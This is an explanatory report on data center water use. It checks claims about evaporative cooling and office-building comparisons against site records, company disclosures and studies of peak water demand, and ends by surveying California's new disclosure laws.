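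Warmer chips also draw more electricity. Measurements on a server with AI chips imply an increase of about 0.28 percent per degree, according to *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, so raising the coolant from 20 °C to 45 °C would add about 7 percent. PUE does not reveal this increase because it counts the extra electricity as computing. For evaporative systems, the paper found total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Ko and colleagues assumed server power did not change with temperature, which probably makes their warm-water design look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Better chip cooling may reduce the extra electricity use.

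In extreme heat, a little water can still save a lot of electricity. A dry cooler's fans have to run much faster as the outside air approaches the temperature of the coolant, and the power they need rises steeply with their speed. Spraying water into the incoming air cools it, so the fans can slow down. An operator with a warm-coolant design may therefore keep a water connection for the hottest days, even if the site cools without water for the rest of the year.

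## How far data centers have given up evaporative cooling

Altman claimed in February 2026 that data centers had already moved away from evaporative cooling. The claim was nearly accurate for the campuses that partners are building for OpenAI, but less accurate for the rented data centers that also run ChatGPT, some of which evaporate water in hot weather. It is false for the industry as a whole.

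### Where ChatGPT runs

OpenAI rents its computing power from other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main suppliers in 2026. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* adds Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. ChatGPT uses Google's infrastructure in several countries, including the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*.

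Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, is designed for about 1.2 gigawatts, and most of its other purpose-built campuses were still under development in January 2026. So even if every building at Abilene had been running when Altman spoke, more than a third of OpenAI's computing would have been elsewhere.

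OpenAI has not published which buildings answer ChatGPT queries or what share of queries each one handles. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the relevant CoreWeave buildings are cooled, and for Microsoft, Google and Amazon they have to rely on company-wide averages. In November, Moon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* that OpenAI had promised to report on the impact of its data centers.

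### Abilene

The best-documented OpenAI site is Abilene, which the developer Crusoe built and Oracle operates. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) says that liquid circulates past the chips in a closed loop and that air-cooled chillers release the heat outdoors. Cooling therefore evaporates no water on site.

Filling the loops takes a million gallons for each of the eight buildings. After that, Crusoe expects maintenance to use about 12,625 gallons per building per year, or 101,000 gallons for the campus, which is about what one American household uses in a year.

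OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives a higher figure, comparing the cooling system's yearly use to that of four average households, or roughly 400,000 gallons. OpenAI's *Stargate Community*, a page about its program of large campuses, quotes a third comparison from Abilene's mayor, who said the site would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. A city of more than 100,000 people uses many millions of gallons a day, so he may have been including the initial fill. All three figures are forecasts, not meter readings, but even the largest is small for a campus of this size.

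*Thirsty Data*, a set of slides on Texas data centers that Gamarra wrote for the Texas research nonprofit HARC, gives very different estimates for Abilene's water use, 4.9 to 7.6 billion gallons a year with water-cooled chillers or 0.6 to 1.3 billion with hybrid ones. Gamarra assumes that the site has water-cooled chillers, which contradicts Crusoe's description. Lockwood's technical reference page on the site also lists it as dry-cooled. Gamarra's estimate is therefore wrong as a description of Abilene, but it roughly shows how much water the builders avoided using.

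Neither Crusoe nor OpenAI gives a figure for the water used to generate the campus's electricity. Crusoe says the campus draws mainly on the region's renewable power through the Texas grid, and that the gas turbines on site are for backup. Running 1.2 gigawatts at full power all year takes 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours. At the 1.29 liters per kilowatt-hour that Ren's team calculated for Texas, generating that electricity would consume about 3.6 billion gallons of water. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true figure should be lower if wind supplies much of the power.

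Dry cooling still saves water overall at Abilene. If it raised the campus's electricity use by a fifth, a pessimistic assumption, power plants would consume another 0.7 billion gallons of water at the Texas average. Gamarra's lowest figure for water-cooled chillers is seven times that.

### Other campuses built for OpenAI

OpenAI says it uses "closed-loop or low-water" cooling at all its Stargate campuses, including Abilene and Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Saline Township in Michigan, and Port Washington and Mount Pleasant in Wisconsin. This wording is looser than Altman's, because a low-water design may still evaporate some water.

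Oracle is more specific about the sites it will operate. *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers* (Grizzel, 2026) describes what amounts to dry cooling. Grizzel says the new AI data centers in New Mexico, Michigan, Wisconsin and Texas use this design, and that cooling them takes "effectively zero" community water. These sites make up most of OpenAI's list.

The New Mexico campus, called Project Jupiter, is unusual because Oracle has also published the water needs of its power supply. In August, Oracle (2026) said each of the four data center buildings would need 2.5 million gallons to fill its loop and no more than 1,000 gallons a year to top it up. The fuel cells that will generate electricity on the site need 960,000 gallons at the start and then about 167,000 gallons a year. Oracle puts the long-term total at about 168,000 gallons a year.

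That total leaves out the kitchens and toilets. In April, Oracle (2026) had estimated drinking-water use at about 20,000 gallons a day, with a promised limit of 60,000. The estimate comes to 7.3 million gallons a year, more than 40 times the total for cooling and power. Cooling at Project Jupiter takes very little water, but a resident who read only the August statement would underestimate how much the campus needs.

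Port Washington has a similar gap between two figures. The developer, Vantage, told The Daily Reporter (2026) that it expected a peak of about 22,000 gallons a day, but *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* lists a request there for 1.2 million gallons a day, about 55 times as much. Han and colleagues describe the same request without naming the town. They say that early reports attributed it to cooling and that the developer later attributed it to fire suppression. The developer's explanation is plausible because fire systems need a high flow for a short time, and it would be consistent with a dry-cooled site.

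### Mount Pleasant still evaporates some water

Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft is building the campus it calls Fairwater, is the exception on OpenAI's list. Microsoft (2025) says its new facilities in the area will use "mostly zero-water cooling solutions", with a smaller fraction of the servers cooled another way. Steve Solomon, a Microsoft vice president, told the public radio network WPR that this small part of the facility uses water for cooling from May to September.

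According to city records reported by The Daily Reporter (2025), the finished campus will take in 8.44 million gallons of water a year and up to 702,000 gallons on its highest day. It will return more than 6 million gallons a year to the sewers, and up to 243,000 gallons a day. The rest presumably evaporates. That is about 460,000 gallons on the highest day but only about 2.4 million over the whole year, or about five such days' worth.

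Other published peaks for the site are lower. Solomon told WPR it was about 350,000 gallons a day, and Urban Milwaukee reports that Microsoft told the state regulator 468,000. The 468,000 figure may cover only part of the project. City records list a peak of 234,000 gallons for the first phase alone, so 468,000 is exactly two phases of that size and 702,000 is three.

The design of Mount Pleasant, one of OpenAI's newest sites, includes evaporative cooling, which Altman said "we don't do". Microsoft can fairly say, however, that the campus rarely evaporates water.

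### Microsoft's older data centers

ChatGPT ran almost entirely in Microsoft's data centers for its first two years, and Microsoft remains one of OpenAI's main suppliers. *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (Priest and Solomon, 2026), written by two Microsoft executives, puts the company's average WUE at 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with 2.3 in the early 2000s. If evaporation had removed all the heat, the 2025 figure would have been above 1.5, so Microsoft now removes roughly a sixth of its heat by evaporation.

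Most of Microsoft's data centers still evaporate water at some time of year. Since 2008 the company's main design has cooled servers with outside air and added evaporation when the temperature rises above 85 °F (29 °C). Priest and Solomon say these data centers use evaporation less than 5 percent of the time in Dublin and Amsterdam, about 10 percent in Virginia and up to 40 percent in Phoenix. Microsoft says they use it about 55 days a year in Georgia.

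About 90 percent of the data centers Microsoft owns are said to use "low- to zero-water" cooling, but that category includes the sites that evaporate water on hot days, even the ones in Phoenix. The remaining tenth presumably includes the sites with older cooling towers, which evaporate water all year.

Microsoft introduced a data center design in 2024 that evaporates no water for cooling. Liquid circulates between the chips and air-cooled chillers. In its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), Microsoft expects each data center with this design to save more than 125 million liters of water a year. The company is also trying to cool most of its equipment with warmer water and reserve colder water for the hottest equipment, which saves electricity. Priest and Solomon describe the new design as an addition to a growing fleet but do not say what share of the fleet uses it so far.

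The effect had hardly begun to show by mid-2025. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports that the company consumed 8.17 billion liters of water in the year to June 2025, 22 percent more than the year before and about twice as much as in 2020. Its electricity use rose 24 percent in the same year, so water consumption per kilowatt-hour fell by less than 2 percent. Data centers take years to build, so a design from 2024 could not have changed much by then. The figures for the next two years will be a better test.

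The fact sheet also gives water and electricity use by location, which few companies do. These figures show how much water use per unit of electricity varies between sites.

| Location | Electricity (million kWh) | Water withdrawn (million liters) | Liters per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 | 18 | 0.01 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,114 | 362 | 0.12 |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2,152 | 264 | 0.12 |
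| San Antonio, Texas | 1,441 | 420 | 0.29 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,382 | 1,292 | 0.94 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954 | 981 | 1.03 |
| Singapore | 339 | 423 | 1.25 |

These ratios use withdrawals and total electricity, so they are not quite WUE values, but they are close enough to show that Phoenix and Quincy still depend heavily on evaporation. The two locations used 20 percent of the electricity at the listed American sites and 56 percent of the water. Phoenix's heat explains its figure. Quincy has a milder climate, so it probably has more of the older cooling towers. About three-quarters of Quincy's water, and nearly all of Singapore's, is recycled or otherwise undrinkable. Using it spares the drinking-water supply, but the water still evaporates.

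The list covers only data centers that Microsoft owns, and those listed account for 43 percent of the company's electricity use. Most of the rest presumably goes to leased data centers, for which Microsoft doesn't publish figures by site. Microsoft also doesn't say which locations OpenAI uses.

Google and Amazon, the other large suppliers, also evaporate water. Google's average of 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour suggests that evaporation removes most of the heat from its data centers, and Amazon uses evaporation when the outside air gets too warm. ChatGPT has therefore very likely answered some queries from data centers that were evaporating water at the time, though nobody outside these companies can say how many queries.

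### The industry as a whole

Xylem estimates that 56 percent of data centers still use evaporative cooling in some form, a figure Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted against Altman. If Altman meant data centers in general, the estimate is enough to refute his claim. But it doesn't distinguish sites that spray water for a few afternoons a year from sites that run cooling towers all year. The other 44 percent have not necessarily given up evaporation, because many small and older data centers have always used ordinary air conditioning.

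Company figures give a better idea of how much evaporation goes on. Han and colleagues compiled American data for 2024 from five of the largest operators and seven firms that rent out data center space, without naming any of them.

| 2024, United States | Lowest WUE | Highest WUE | Average WUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five large operators | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.55 |
| Seven firms that rent out space | 0.06 | 1.28 | 0.65 |

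Evaporation removed about a third of the heat in both groups, by the same rough method used for Microsoft. Companies at the bottom of the range have nearly stopped evaporating water, while those at the top do it most of the time.

One of the five large operators raises the group's average. It used 35 percent of the group's computing electricity but consumed 73 percent of its water, and its WUE of 1.13 is close to what Google reports. The other four average 0.22. The five companies account for about 86 percent of the computing electricity used by large American operators, so their average is fairly reliable. The seven rental firms account for only 22 percent of the computing electricity used in their category, and firms that publish no data may have higher WUEs.

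All these figures predate most of the data centers designed for warm coolant, so the averages have probably fallen since. But Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) describes evaporative cooling as "especially common in newer, larger facilities", the reverse of Altman's account. The report may partly be comparing large data centers with small server rooms, which rarely evaporate water whatever their age. In defending Project Jupiter, OpenAI's supplier Oracle (2026) also treated evaporation as current practice elsewhere, saying that closed-loop cooling "isn't something all data center operators choose" and that evaporative sites need millions of gallons a day.

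Some operators have stopped using evaporative cooling under outside pressure. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* reports that southern Nevada has banned it in new developments. In Uruguay, Google switched a planned data center to air cooling after the worst drought in seven decades and public opposition to the 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day it would have needed. Operators face less pressure to change where water is plentiful or a company is willing to pay for new pipes.

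### A closed loop and 8 million gallons a day

According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, Meta advertises a closed loop at its data center campus in Lebanon, Indiana, a small city northwest of Indianapolis. The campus is being built for AI and Meta's main products. Meta has secured 8 million gallons of water a day for outdoor evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

It has a wastewater capacity of 4 million gallons a day, so up to half of that water could return to the sewers. Evaporating the other 4 million gallons each day would remove the heat from about 425 megawatts of equipment running around the clock. Evaporation could therefore do a large part of the cooling on a hot day.

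The Lebanon data center is a new design. It is still under construction, its servers use liquid cooling, and its full water supply won't be available until 2031. Han and colleagues also describe a planned data center in Virginia that could use up to 8 million gallons of water a day when complete. Unless these plans change, some of the largest data centers in the United States will still be evaporating water in the 2030s.

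A modern data center doesn't have to evaporate water, but its owner may still decide to. Meta has a reason for choosing evaporative cooling, which saves electricity when power is scarcest.

### The office-building comparison

Altman's suppliers had been comparing a very large modern data center to an office building for months before he did so in September, but they meant very different offices.

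OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe give figures for an office building's water use that differ by as much as a factor of 20. OpenAI equates a medium-sized office building's use with that of four households, or about 1,100 gallons a day. Oracle says a typical office building uses 20,000 gallons a day. Crusoe says a large one uses 8 million gallons a year, or about 22,000 a day. Crusoe compares that yearly figure to the initial fill at Abilene, not to the site's yearly use.

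Cooley and Shimabuku used a reasonable benchmark, the 18,000 gallons of water a day that a large office building uses on average. Most of the existing data centers they studied used more than that, but some of the new sites use less.

| Site | Gallons a day | Multiple of a large office building |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, cooling only | 280 to 1,100 | less than 0.1 |
| Project Jupiter, average | about 20,500 | 1.1 |
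| Port Washington, expected peak | 22,000 | 1.2 |
| Mount Pleasant, average when complete | 23,000 | 1.3 |
| Mount Pleasant, highest day | 702,000 | 39 |
| Colossus, highest billing period of 2025 | 381,000 | 21 |
| Lebanon, reserved for hot days | 8 million | 444 |

Colossus, the large Memphis data center that xAI built for its Grok models, was less than two years old when Daily Memphian's *What a year’s worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025) examined its utility bills. Its water use peaked between early August and early September at well under half of the million gallons a day that early projections had suggested, which is still far more than an office building uses.

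The rows for single days need some allowance, because office buildings also use more water on some days than others. Ordinary customers of a public water system use 1.5 to 2.5 times their average on the highest day, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, so a large office might reach 45,000 gallons. Mount Pleasant's peak would be about 16 times that, and Lebanon's reserved supply almost 180 times.

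Altman's comparison to an office building is fair for a dry-cooled campus such as Project Jupiter, as long as it covers only the water used on site. It leaves out the water used to generate electricity, and such a campus needs far more electricity than an office building, on the order of a gigawatt. *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need?* (Landers, 2026) reports experts' warnings that keeping water use low at a proposed OpenAI site in Georgia will increase the water consumed in generating its power.

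Comparing a data center's water use to an office building's is usually wrong for data centers that evaporate water, though an annual average can hide this. The Mount Pleasant data center will use only slightly more water than a large office building over a full year, but on its hottest day it may need as much water as 39 such buildings.

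## Yearly totals, peak days and local water supplies

Much of the case against worrying about AI's water use relies on national yearly totals, which don't show what happens on days like Mount Pleasant's hottest. The totals are small, but how small depends on which water they are compared with.

### The national share

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says data centers' direct use makes up about 2 percent of American water consumption. Direct use includes cooling and other use on site but not power plants or chip factories. The figure comes from the American Water Works Association, which represents utilities.

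The 2 percent figure is almost certainly too high. According to the same briefing, data centers used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or 47 million gallons a day. That is close to Masley's estimate of 50 million, which he puts at 0.04 percent of national consumption. If 17 billion gallons a year were 2 percent of national consumption, the country would consume only 2.3 billion gallons a day, about half of what public water system customers alone consume. The association may have meant a share of public supply, of which 47 million gallons a day would be about 1.1 percent.

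Public supply is a better benchmark for data centers' water use than total national water use. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that data centers get 97 percent of their on-site water from municipal systems, whereas most irrigation water never passes through a treatment plant. Masley's comparison with golf, which consumes about thirty times as much water as data centers do on site, has the same problem. Han and colleagues cite a national survey in which golf courses took only 7 to 9 percent of their water from municipal drinking supplies. Counting only that water, golf uses two to three times as much as data centers.

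### Why 1 percent of withdrawals can be 7 percent of consumption

In their baseline projection, Han and colleagues expect American data centers to withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons of water in 2030. That would be 0.6 to 1.1 percent of public water systems' withdrawals, but data centers would account for 4 to 7 percent of the water those systems' customers consume.

Data centers account for 0.6 percent of withdrawals but 4 percent of consumption because they evaporate much more of their water than other customers do. About 75 percent of the water a data center takes evaporates, more than six times the roughly 12 percent consumed across public water systems as a whole.

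By the same method, data centers in 2024 accounted for about 0.2 percent of public withdrawals and 1.3 to 1.5 percent of consumption. The projected shares for 2030 may be slightly too high, because they compare data centers' water use in 2030 with everyone's average use from 2010 to 2020.

The consumption share matters most in dry river basins, where towns downstream depend on treated wastewater flowing back into the river. But neither share shows whether a particular utility can deliver enough water on a hot afternoon.

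### How high the peaks are

Operators rarely publish their daily water use, so Han and colleagues estimated peaking factors from utility reports, contracts and planning documents. In West Des Moines, Iowa, for example, one large data center used 4.3 times its monthly average in its peak month, according to its bills. Because water use also varies within a month, the researchers multiplied that figure by 1.5, the minimum adjustment in California's rules for water systems, to get a daily peaking factor of about 6.5.

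| Place | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, Oregon | 2.2 | Measured in the part of the system where a data center uses most of the water |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 2.2 | Estimated from monthly readings |
| Northern Virginia, all data centers | 3.5 to 3.7 | Estimated from utility data |
| Lebanon, Indiana | at least 6.3 | Inferred from the reserved supply |
| West Des Moines, Iowa | 6.5 | Estimated from monthly bills |
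| Leesburg, Virginia | 8 or more | Inferred from the reserved supply |
| Prince William County, Virginia | 10 | Measured for the utility's data centers in 2024 |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | more than 30 | Planned |

The two lowest values come from sites with cooling towers, which evaporate water all year. The higher values mostly come from sites that use dry cooling for most of the year and evaporate water in hot weather. A high peaking factor can therefore indicate low yearly use.

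The Lebanon contract gives an average of 4 million gallons a day and a peak of 8 million, so the peak is only twice the average. Han and colleagues treat that average as a placeholder and substitute a lower one based on Meta's other American data centers, which raises the ratio to 6.3. The substitution is sensible, since Meta says the site will use no water for most of the year, but the ratio is still an inference. Reserved supplies also include a safety margin, so the actual peaks may be lower.

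In 2022, the West Des Moines utility said it would consider further data center projects only if they could substantially reduce their peak water use.

### What 100 megawatts can need

Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of computing requires a utility to set aside 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. The top of the range is for cooling towers with an average WUE of 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour. A peaking factor of 2.5 raises that to 3 liters on the peak day. Because a quarter of the water is discharged, the site must take in 4 liters for every 3 it evaporates. At 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, that comes to about 2.5 million gallons.

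A site that uses dry coolers with evaporative assistance might average 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, with a peaking factor of 6.5. The same steps give about 0.8 million gallons, which the researchers round up to 1 million for safety. They halve that to 0.5 million for new data centers whose liquid-cooled servers can use warmer coolant.

Switching from cooling towers to dry coolers with assistance thus cuts yearly water use to an eighth of what it was, but it cuts the supply a utility must reserve only to two-fifths. In hot climates the requirement could exceed 5 million gallons a day, according to the study, but that figure relies on the surprisingly high Arizona readings.

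### The projection for 2030

To estimate national withdrawals, Han and colleagues multiply projected computing electricity by the average WUE that companies reported for 2024, then convert the result from consumption to withdrawals. The baseline gives an average of 223 to 402 million gallons a day in 2030. Multiplying by a national peaking factor of 4.5 gives a required capacity of 1,003 to 1,809 million gallons a day. Subtracting the capacity that data centers needed in 2024, calculated the same way, leaves 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity.

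They ran two more scenarios in which WUE improves every year. After reviewing 17 water projects, six of them connected to data centers, they estimated the cost at $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day.

| Scenario | Yearly fall in WUE | New capacity by 2030 (million gallons a day) | Value of that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 697 to 1,451 | $7 billion to $58 billion |
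| Moderate | 5% | 431 to 972 | $4 billion to $39 billion |
| Optimistic | 10% | 227 to 604 | $2 billion to $24 billion |

Some of this capacity already exists, so these amounts are not the cost of new construction. The researchers compare the baseline with New York City's supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the baseline is peak capacity reserved in many places, whose hottest days don't coincide, while the New York figure is one city's average use.

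The result depends heavily on three assumptions, one of which is how fast computing grows. The study assumes computing equipment in American data centers will use 411 to 731 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, more than the 295 to 612 billion in the EPRI scenarios that Masanet used. Using 295 billion in the low baseline would reduce the new capacity from 697 million gallons a day to about 410 million.

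The choice of WUE values affects the estimate even more. When Han and colleagues replaced the companies' figures with values from another research group's model, which start about three times as high, the requirement rose to between 1,767 and 3,730 million gallons a day. The figures they originally chose are easier to defend because companies reported them.

The third assumption, the peaking factor of 4.5, is the most questionable, though the researchers call it conservative. They took the combined factor for Northern Virginia, about 3.6, and added 25% as a reserve. But many data centers in Northern Virginia use dry cooling, while the national average WUE is heavily influenced by companies that evaporate water for most of the year. Multiplying that average by 4.5 gives a national peak of about 2.7 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour, close to the 3 liters the study assumes for cooling towers.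 In effect, the baseline treats nearly all new data centers as if they had cooling towers.

The study's estimates for newer designs suggest a smaller requirement. If all the computing added by 2030 needed 0.5 to 1 million gallons a day per 100 megawatts, utilities would have to provide roughly 160 to 660 million gallons a day. This is close to the optimistic scenario, so that scenario is probably a better guide than the baseline unless many operators return to cooling towers. It would still be a lot of water for the towns that have to supply it.

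### The Dalles

Google opened its first data center in The Dalles, a small city on the Columbia River in Oregon, in 2006. Oregon Public Broadcasting (2026) reports that the company's water use there rose from 104 million gallons in 2012 to 434 million in 2024, while the population grew 12 percent to about 16,200. In *Thirst for Data*, a report from the University of Colorado's law school, Anderson and Stellato put Google's 2025 use at roughly 550 million gallons, nearly 40 percent of the city's total. Mike Rogoway of The Oregonian, who obtained the city's records, also told Columbia Journalism Review that Google's share was 40 percent and was likely to keep growing as the company added buildings.

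Google's share of the water lost to evaporation may be much higher than 40 percent. If that figure refers to water delivered, and the national averages for evaporation apply, Google accounts for about four-fifths of the city's loss. The true share is probably lower, because people in a dry town water their gardens in summer.

The Dalles is a poor example of the peak problem because its measured peak factor of 2.2 is within the normal range for ordinary customers. Google's cooling towers there need a lot of water all year, so the problem is the yearly total, even though it is a trivial share of national water use.

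The city now wants to more than triple the capacity of its reservoir by about 2040. A bill in Congress would give the city the surrounding national forest land so that it could raise the dam without a federal environmental review (Ehrlich, 2026, *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*). The city draws almost 85 percent of its water from the Dog River, and environmental groups fear that taking more will harm threatened salmon and steelhead downstream.

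City officials deny that the reservoir is for Google. "Google is really not a factor in this at all," Mayor Richard Mays told Ehrlich, adding that the city had planned the expansion anyway. John DeVoe of the environmental group WaterWatch of Oregon called Google the "great driver of demand". Google accounts for most of the growth in the city's water use since 2012, which supports DeVoe's claim about demand. The city's 2024 water plan also allows about 1 million gallons a day for an unnamed "large industrial user", which matches Google's use at the time. By 2025 Google was using about 1.5 million gallons a day.

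Google has paid for some of the extra supply. In a 2021 deal it agreed to spend $28.5 million on wells, storage tanks and pumps, in return for tax breaks and a guaranteed amount of water each year. It also gave the city rights to pump up to 3.88 million gallons of groundwater a day, rights it had acquired with the site of a former aluminum smelter. Columbia Gorge News reports that Google later handed over a system for storing water in the aquifer.

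A right to pump groundwater does not guarantee that there is water to pump. The smelter drew so much groundwater that it helped lead the state to list the area as critical, and levels began to stabilize only after the smelter closed in the early 2000s.

The planned works, including the reservoir, will cost about $260 million over 20 years. According to Ehrlich, revenue from Google, including property taxes, should cover almost a quarter of that, and loans and higher water rates should cover the rest. She reports that rates are expected to rise 7 percent by 2036. That increase is modest, but Google will pay for a smaller share of the expansion than its two-fifths share of the water.

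Data centers can use a small share of a city's water even where the industry is large. In Hillsboro, also in Oregon, they received about 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76 percent of the total, according to the City of Hillsboro (2026). The city supplies about 6.3 billion gallons a year, half of it to industry, so Google's 550 million gallons would be less than a tenth of Hillsboro's demand.

### Newton County

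In Newton County, Georgia, the existing water system could not supply the 6 million gallons a day that a new data center requested.

The size of such a request depends largely on the cooling system. By the study's estimates, 6 million gallons a day could serve 240 megawatts of computing with cooling towers, or 1,200 megawatts with the newest designs. A county can't tell from the number of gallons alone whether a project is very large or uses a lot of water for its computing capacity.

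Residents may also pay more for water. Han and colleagues cite a projection that rates in the county will rise 33 percent over two years without outside funding, compared with a usual increase of about 2 percent a year. The increase isn't due to data centers alone, since the new works would also serve other industry and future growth, but it is still much larger than any expected in The Dalles.

A utility's rates also affect who pays. The Congressional Research Service notes that some systems charge less per gallon as a customer uses more, partly to attract industry. A data center with these rates could pay a low price for water that required expensive new equipment to deliver.

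### What the remedies cost

Dry cooling eliminates the peak in water use but uses more electricity on the hottest afternoons. It can work on a very large scale, as it does in Loudoun County, Virginia. In 2024 the county's main water utility served data centers with about 4,000 megawatts of computing, whose combined water use peaked at 10.9 million gallons a day. That is about 0.27 million gallons per 100 megawatts, well below the study's range for evaporative cooling. Han and colleagues estimate that the same data centers would need 20 to 50 million gallons a day if they all used evaporative cooling. The utility had less than 30 million gallons a day to spare in 2022.

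The researchers would like operators to be able to switch between cooling methods, using water when the power grid is under strain and dry cooling when the water system is. This would work less well in a heat wave, which strains both. Plentiful midday solar power would let operators run dry coolers during some of the hours when evaporation is highest, but it would not help on a hot evening.

Reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, still evaporates, so a river that used to receive the wastewater gets less. According to the Congressional Research Service, a site also needs a separate network of pipes nearby, may have to treat the water again to protect its equipment, and may face other customers who want the same water. Costs varied widely among the projects in the study. A wastewater recycling plant connected with a data center cost about $6 million per million gallons a day, while a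 reuse project in San Diego cost $46 million per million gallons a day.

A few operators drill their own wells instead of using the public system. Meta plans to cool a data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, with groundwater. According to local reporting cited by the Congressional Research Service, Meta has registered to use more than 23 million gallons a day but expects to average 1.5 million. Such wells avoid the need for a bigger treatment plant, but other users may depend on the same aquifer.

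Companies can also pay for new public capacity. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company agreed to spend $25 million on water and sewer improvements to secure about 0.64 million gallons a day, or roughly $40 million per million gallons of daily capacity. Elsewhere in Virginia, a data center project that would receive up to 8 million gallons a day, about 30 times as much as the town's largest current customer, needs around $300 million of work, which local officials expect the operator to pay for. These sums are small compared with the cost of a large AI data center, so there is little reason for residents to bear them.

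Han and colleagues propose that companies commit to being "Pipe Neutral", adding at least as much capacity as they take. They measure this with a score:

**water capacity impact = (capacity added − capacity allocated) ÷ capacity available**

Suppose a town has 2 million gallons of water a day to spare and a data center reserves 1.2 million. If the company adds no new supply, the score is −0.6, because the data center has reserved 60 percent of the town's spare water. If the company adds 1.2 million gallons a day, the score is 0. A score below −1 means the town can't meet the request, as in Newton County.

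This is a better test than the more common promise to be "water positive", which means restoring more water over a year than the company consumes. Planting trees in a watershed doesn't reduce the load on a pumping station in July.

Water capacity can take years to build even when a company pays for it. The project that will supply Meta's data center in Lebanon, for example, should take about six. A new treatment plant also doesn't create a new source of water. "Money can't buy more snowpack," Ren said in an interview with Danelski. Where a river or aquifer has no water to spare, a company has to use dry cooling, find reclaimed water that nobody downstream needs, or build elsewhere.

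## What companies disclose and what new laws require

Most water figures that data center operators publish are yearly totals across all their sites. A town can't use these totals to work out how much water to hold in reserve for July, and nobody can use them to check what Altman said about water use per query. California passed laws in September 2026 that will lead to more disclosure about individual buildings, though less than their sponsors first proposed.

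### What outsiders can check

An outsider would need to know four things to check Altman's figure for the water used by a query: how much electricity the query used, which data center processed it, how much water that data center used per kilowatt-hour, and which power plants supplied the data center. OpenAI has disclosed only the electricity use, as an average it gave without explanation in June 2025.

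Ren told Becker that the outside temperature and the length of the answer also matter, and that no single convenient statistic could cover so many factors. Kiparsky told her that the public information "seems all over the place" and that this was "the whole reason" the governor should sign two disclosure bills then on his desk.

Those bills could supply only part of what Ren listed. A law can make an operator report a building's location, cooling system and water use, but a water meter doesn't show how many queries the computers inside answered or how long the answers were. Even with complete records for every building, the almond claim would remain unconfirmed until OpenAI published its own query figures.

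Some companies disclose more than a companywide total. Microsoft publishes yearly figures for places where it owns data centers, and Oracle and Crusoe have published forecasts for some of OpenAI's campuses. But much of the best evidence on individual sites, including The Dalles and Mount Pleasant, has come from local government records.

OpenAI has promised an impact report. If it gives a yearly water total for the company's campuses, that will help their neighbors a little. But readers couldn't use the total to check the per-query figure unless OpenAI also published the mean electricity use of a query and the water use of the rented data centers where many queries are processed.

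### Newsom's veto in 2025

California's first attempt at a disclosure law was Assembly Bill (AB) 93, by Assemblymember Diane Papan. It would have required a data center's owner to give its water supplier an estimate of expected use before applying for a business license, and a report of annual use before renewing it. According to LegiScan's *CA AB93*, the city or county would have received only the owner's sworn statement that the supplier had the estimate or report.

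Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 93, a data center bill, in October 2025. He wrote in his veto message that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements about operational details" without understanding the full effect on businesses and their customers, according to Briefly's *California cracks down on water theft but spares data centers*. He also said California was well placed to support data center construction. Lawmakers had introduced four data center bills that year, and AB 93 was one of two that reached his desk, according to Bisnow's *Newsom Issues Split Decision On California Data Center Bills*.

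The same weekend, he signed the other bill, which lets state officials study whether data centers raise other customers' electricity prices. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), lawmakers had already weakened that bill, which originally authorized a special electricity tariff.

Newsom's objection to "operational details" fits AB 93 poorly. The bill required an estimate and a yearly total of water use, and any site with a water meter already has the yearly total. The phrase would better describe the monthly energy data proposed in another California bill a few months later.

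In a July 2026 poll by the Public Policy Institute of California, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed an AI data center in their community, according to *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026). Oakley, Gilroy and Richmond had halted new projects, and San Francisco and Oakland were considering doing the same. On 21 September, Newsom signed seven data center bills, which LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) called a pivot from his past vetoes. Maxwell wrote that opposition had also been growing for months across the rest of the country, partly because of data centers' demand for electricity and water.

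### The California laws

Three of the seven laws make data centers pay for their grid connections and the upgrades they require. A fourth ends blanket exemptions from environmental review. Projects that want faster handling of court challenges must meet state standards for energy, water and fuel use, according to the governor's office's summary in Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). The other three laws require disclosure but differ considerably in what they would reveal.

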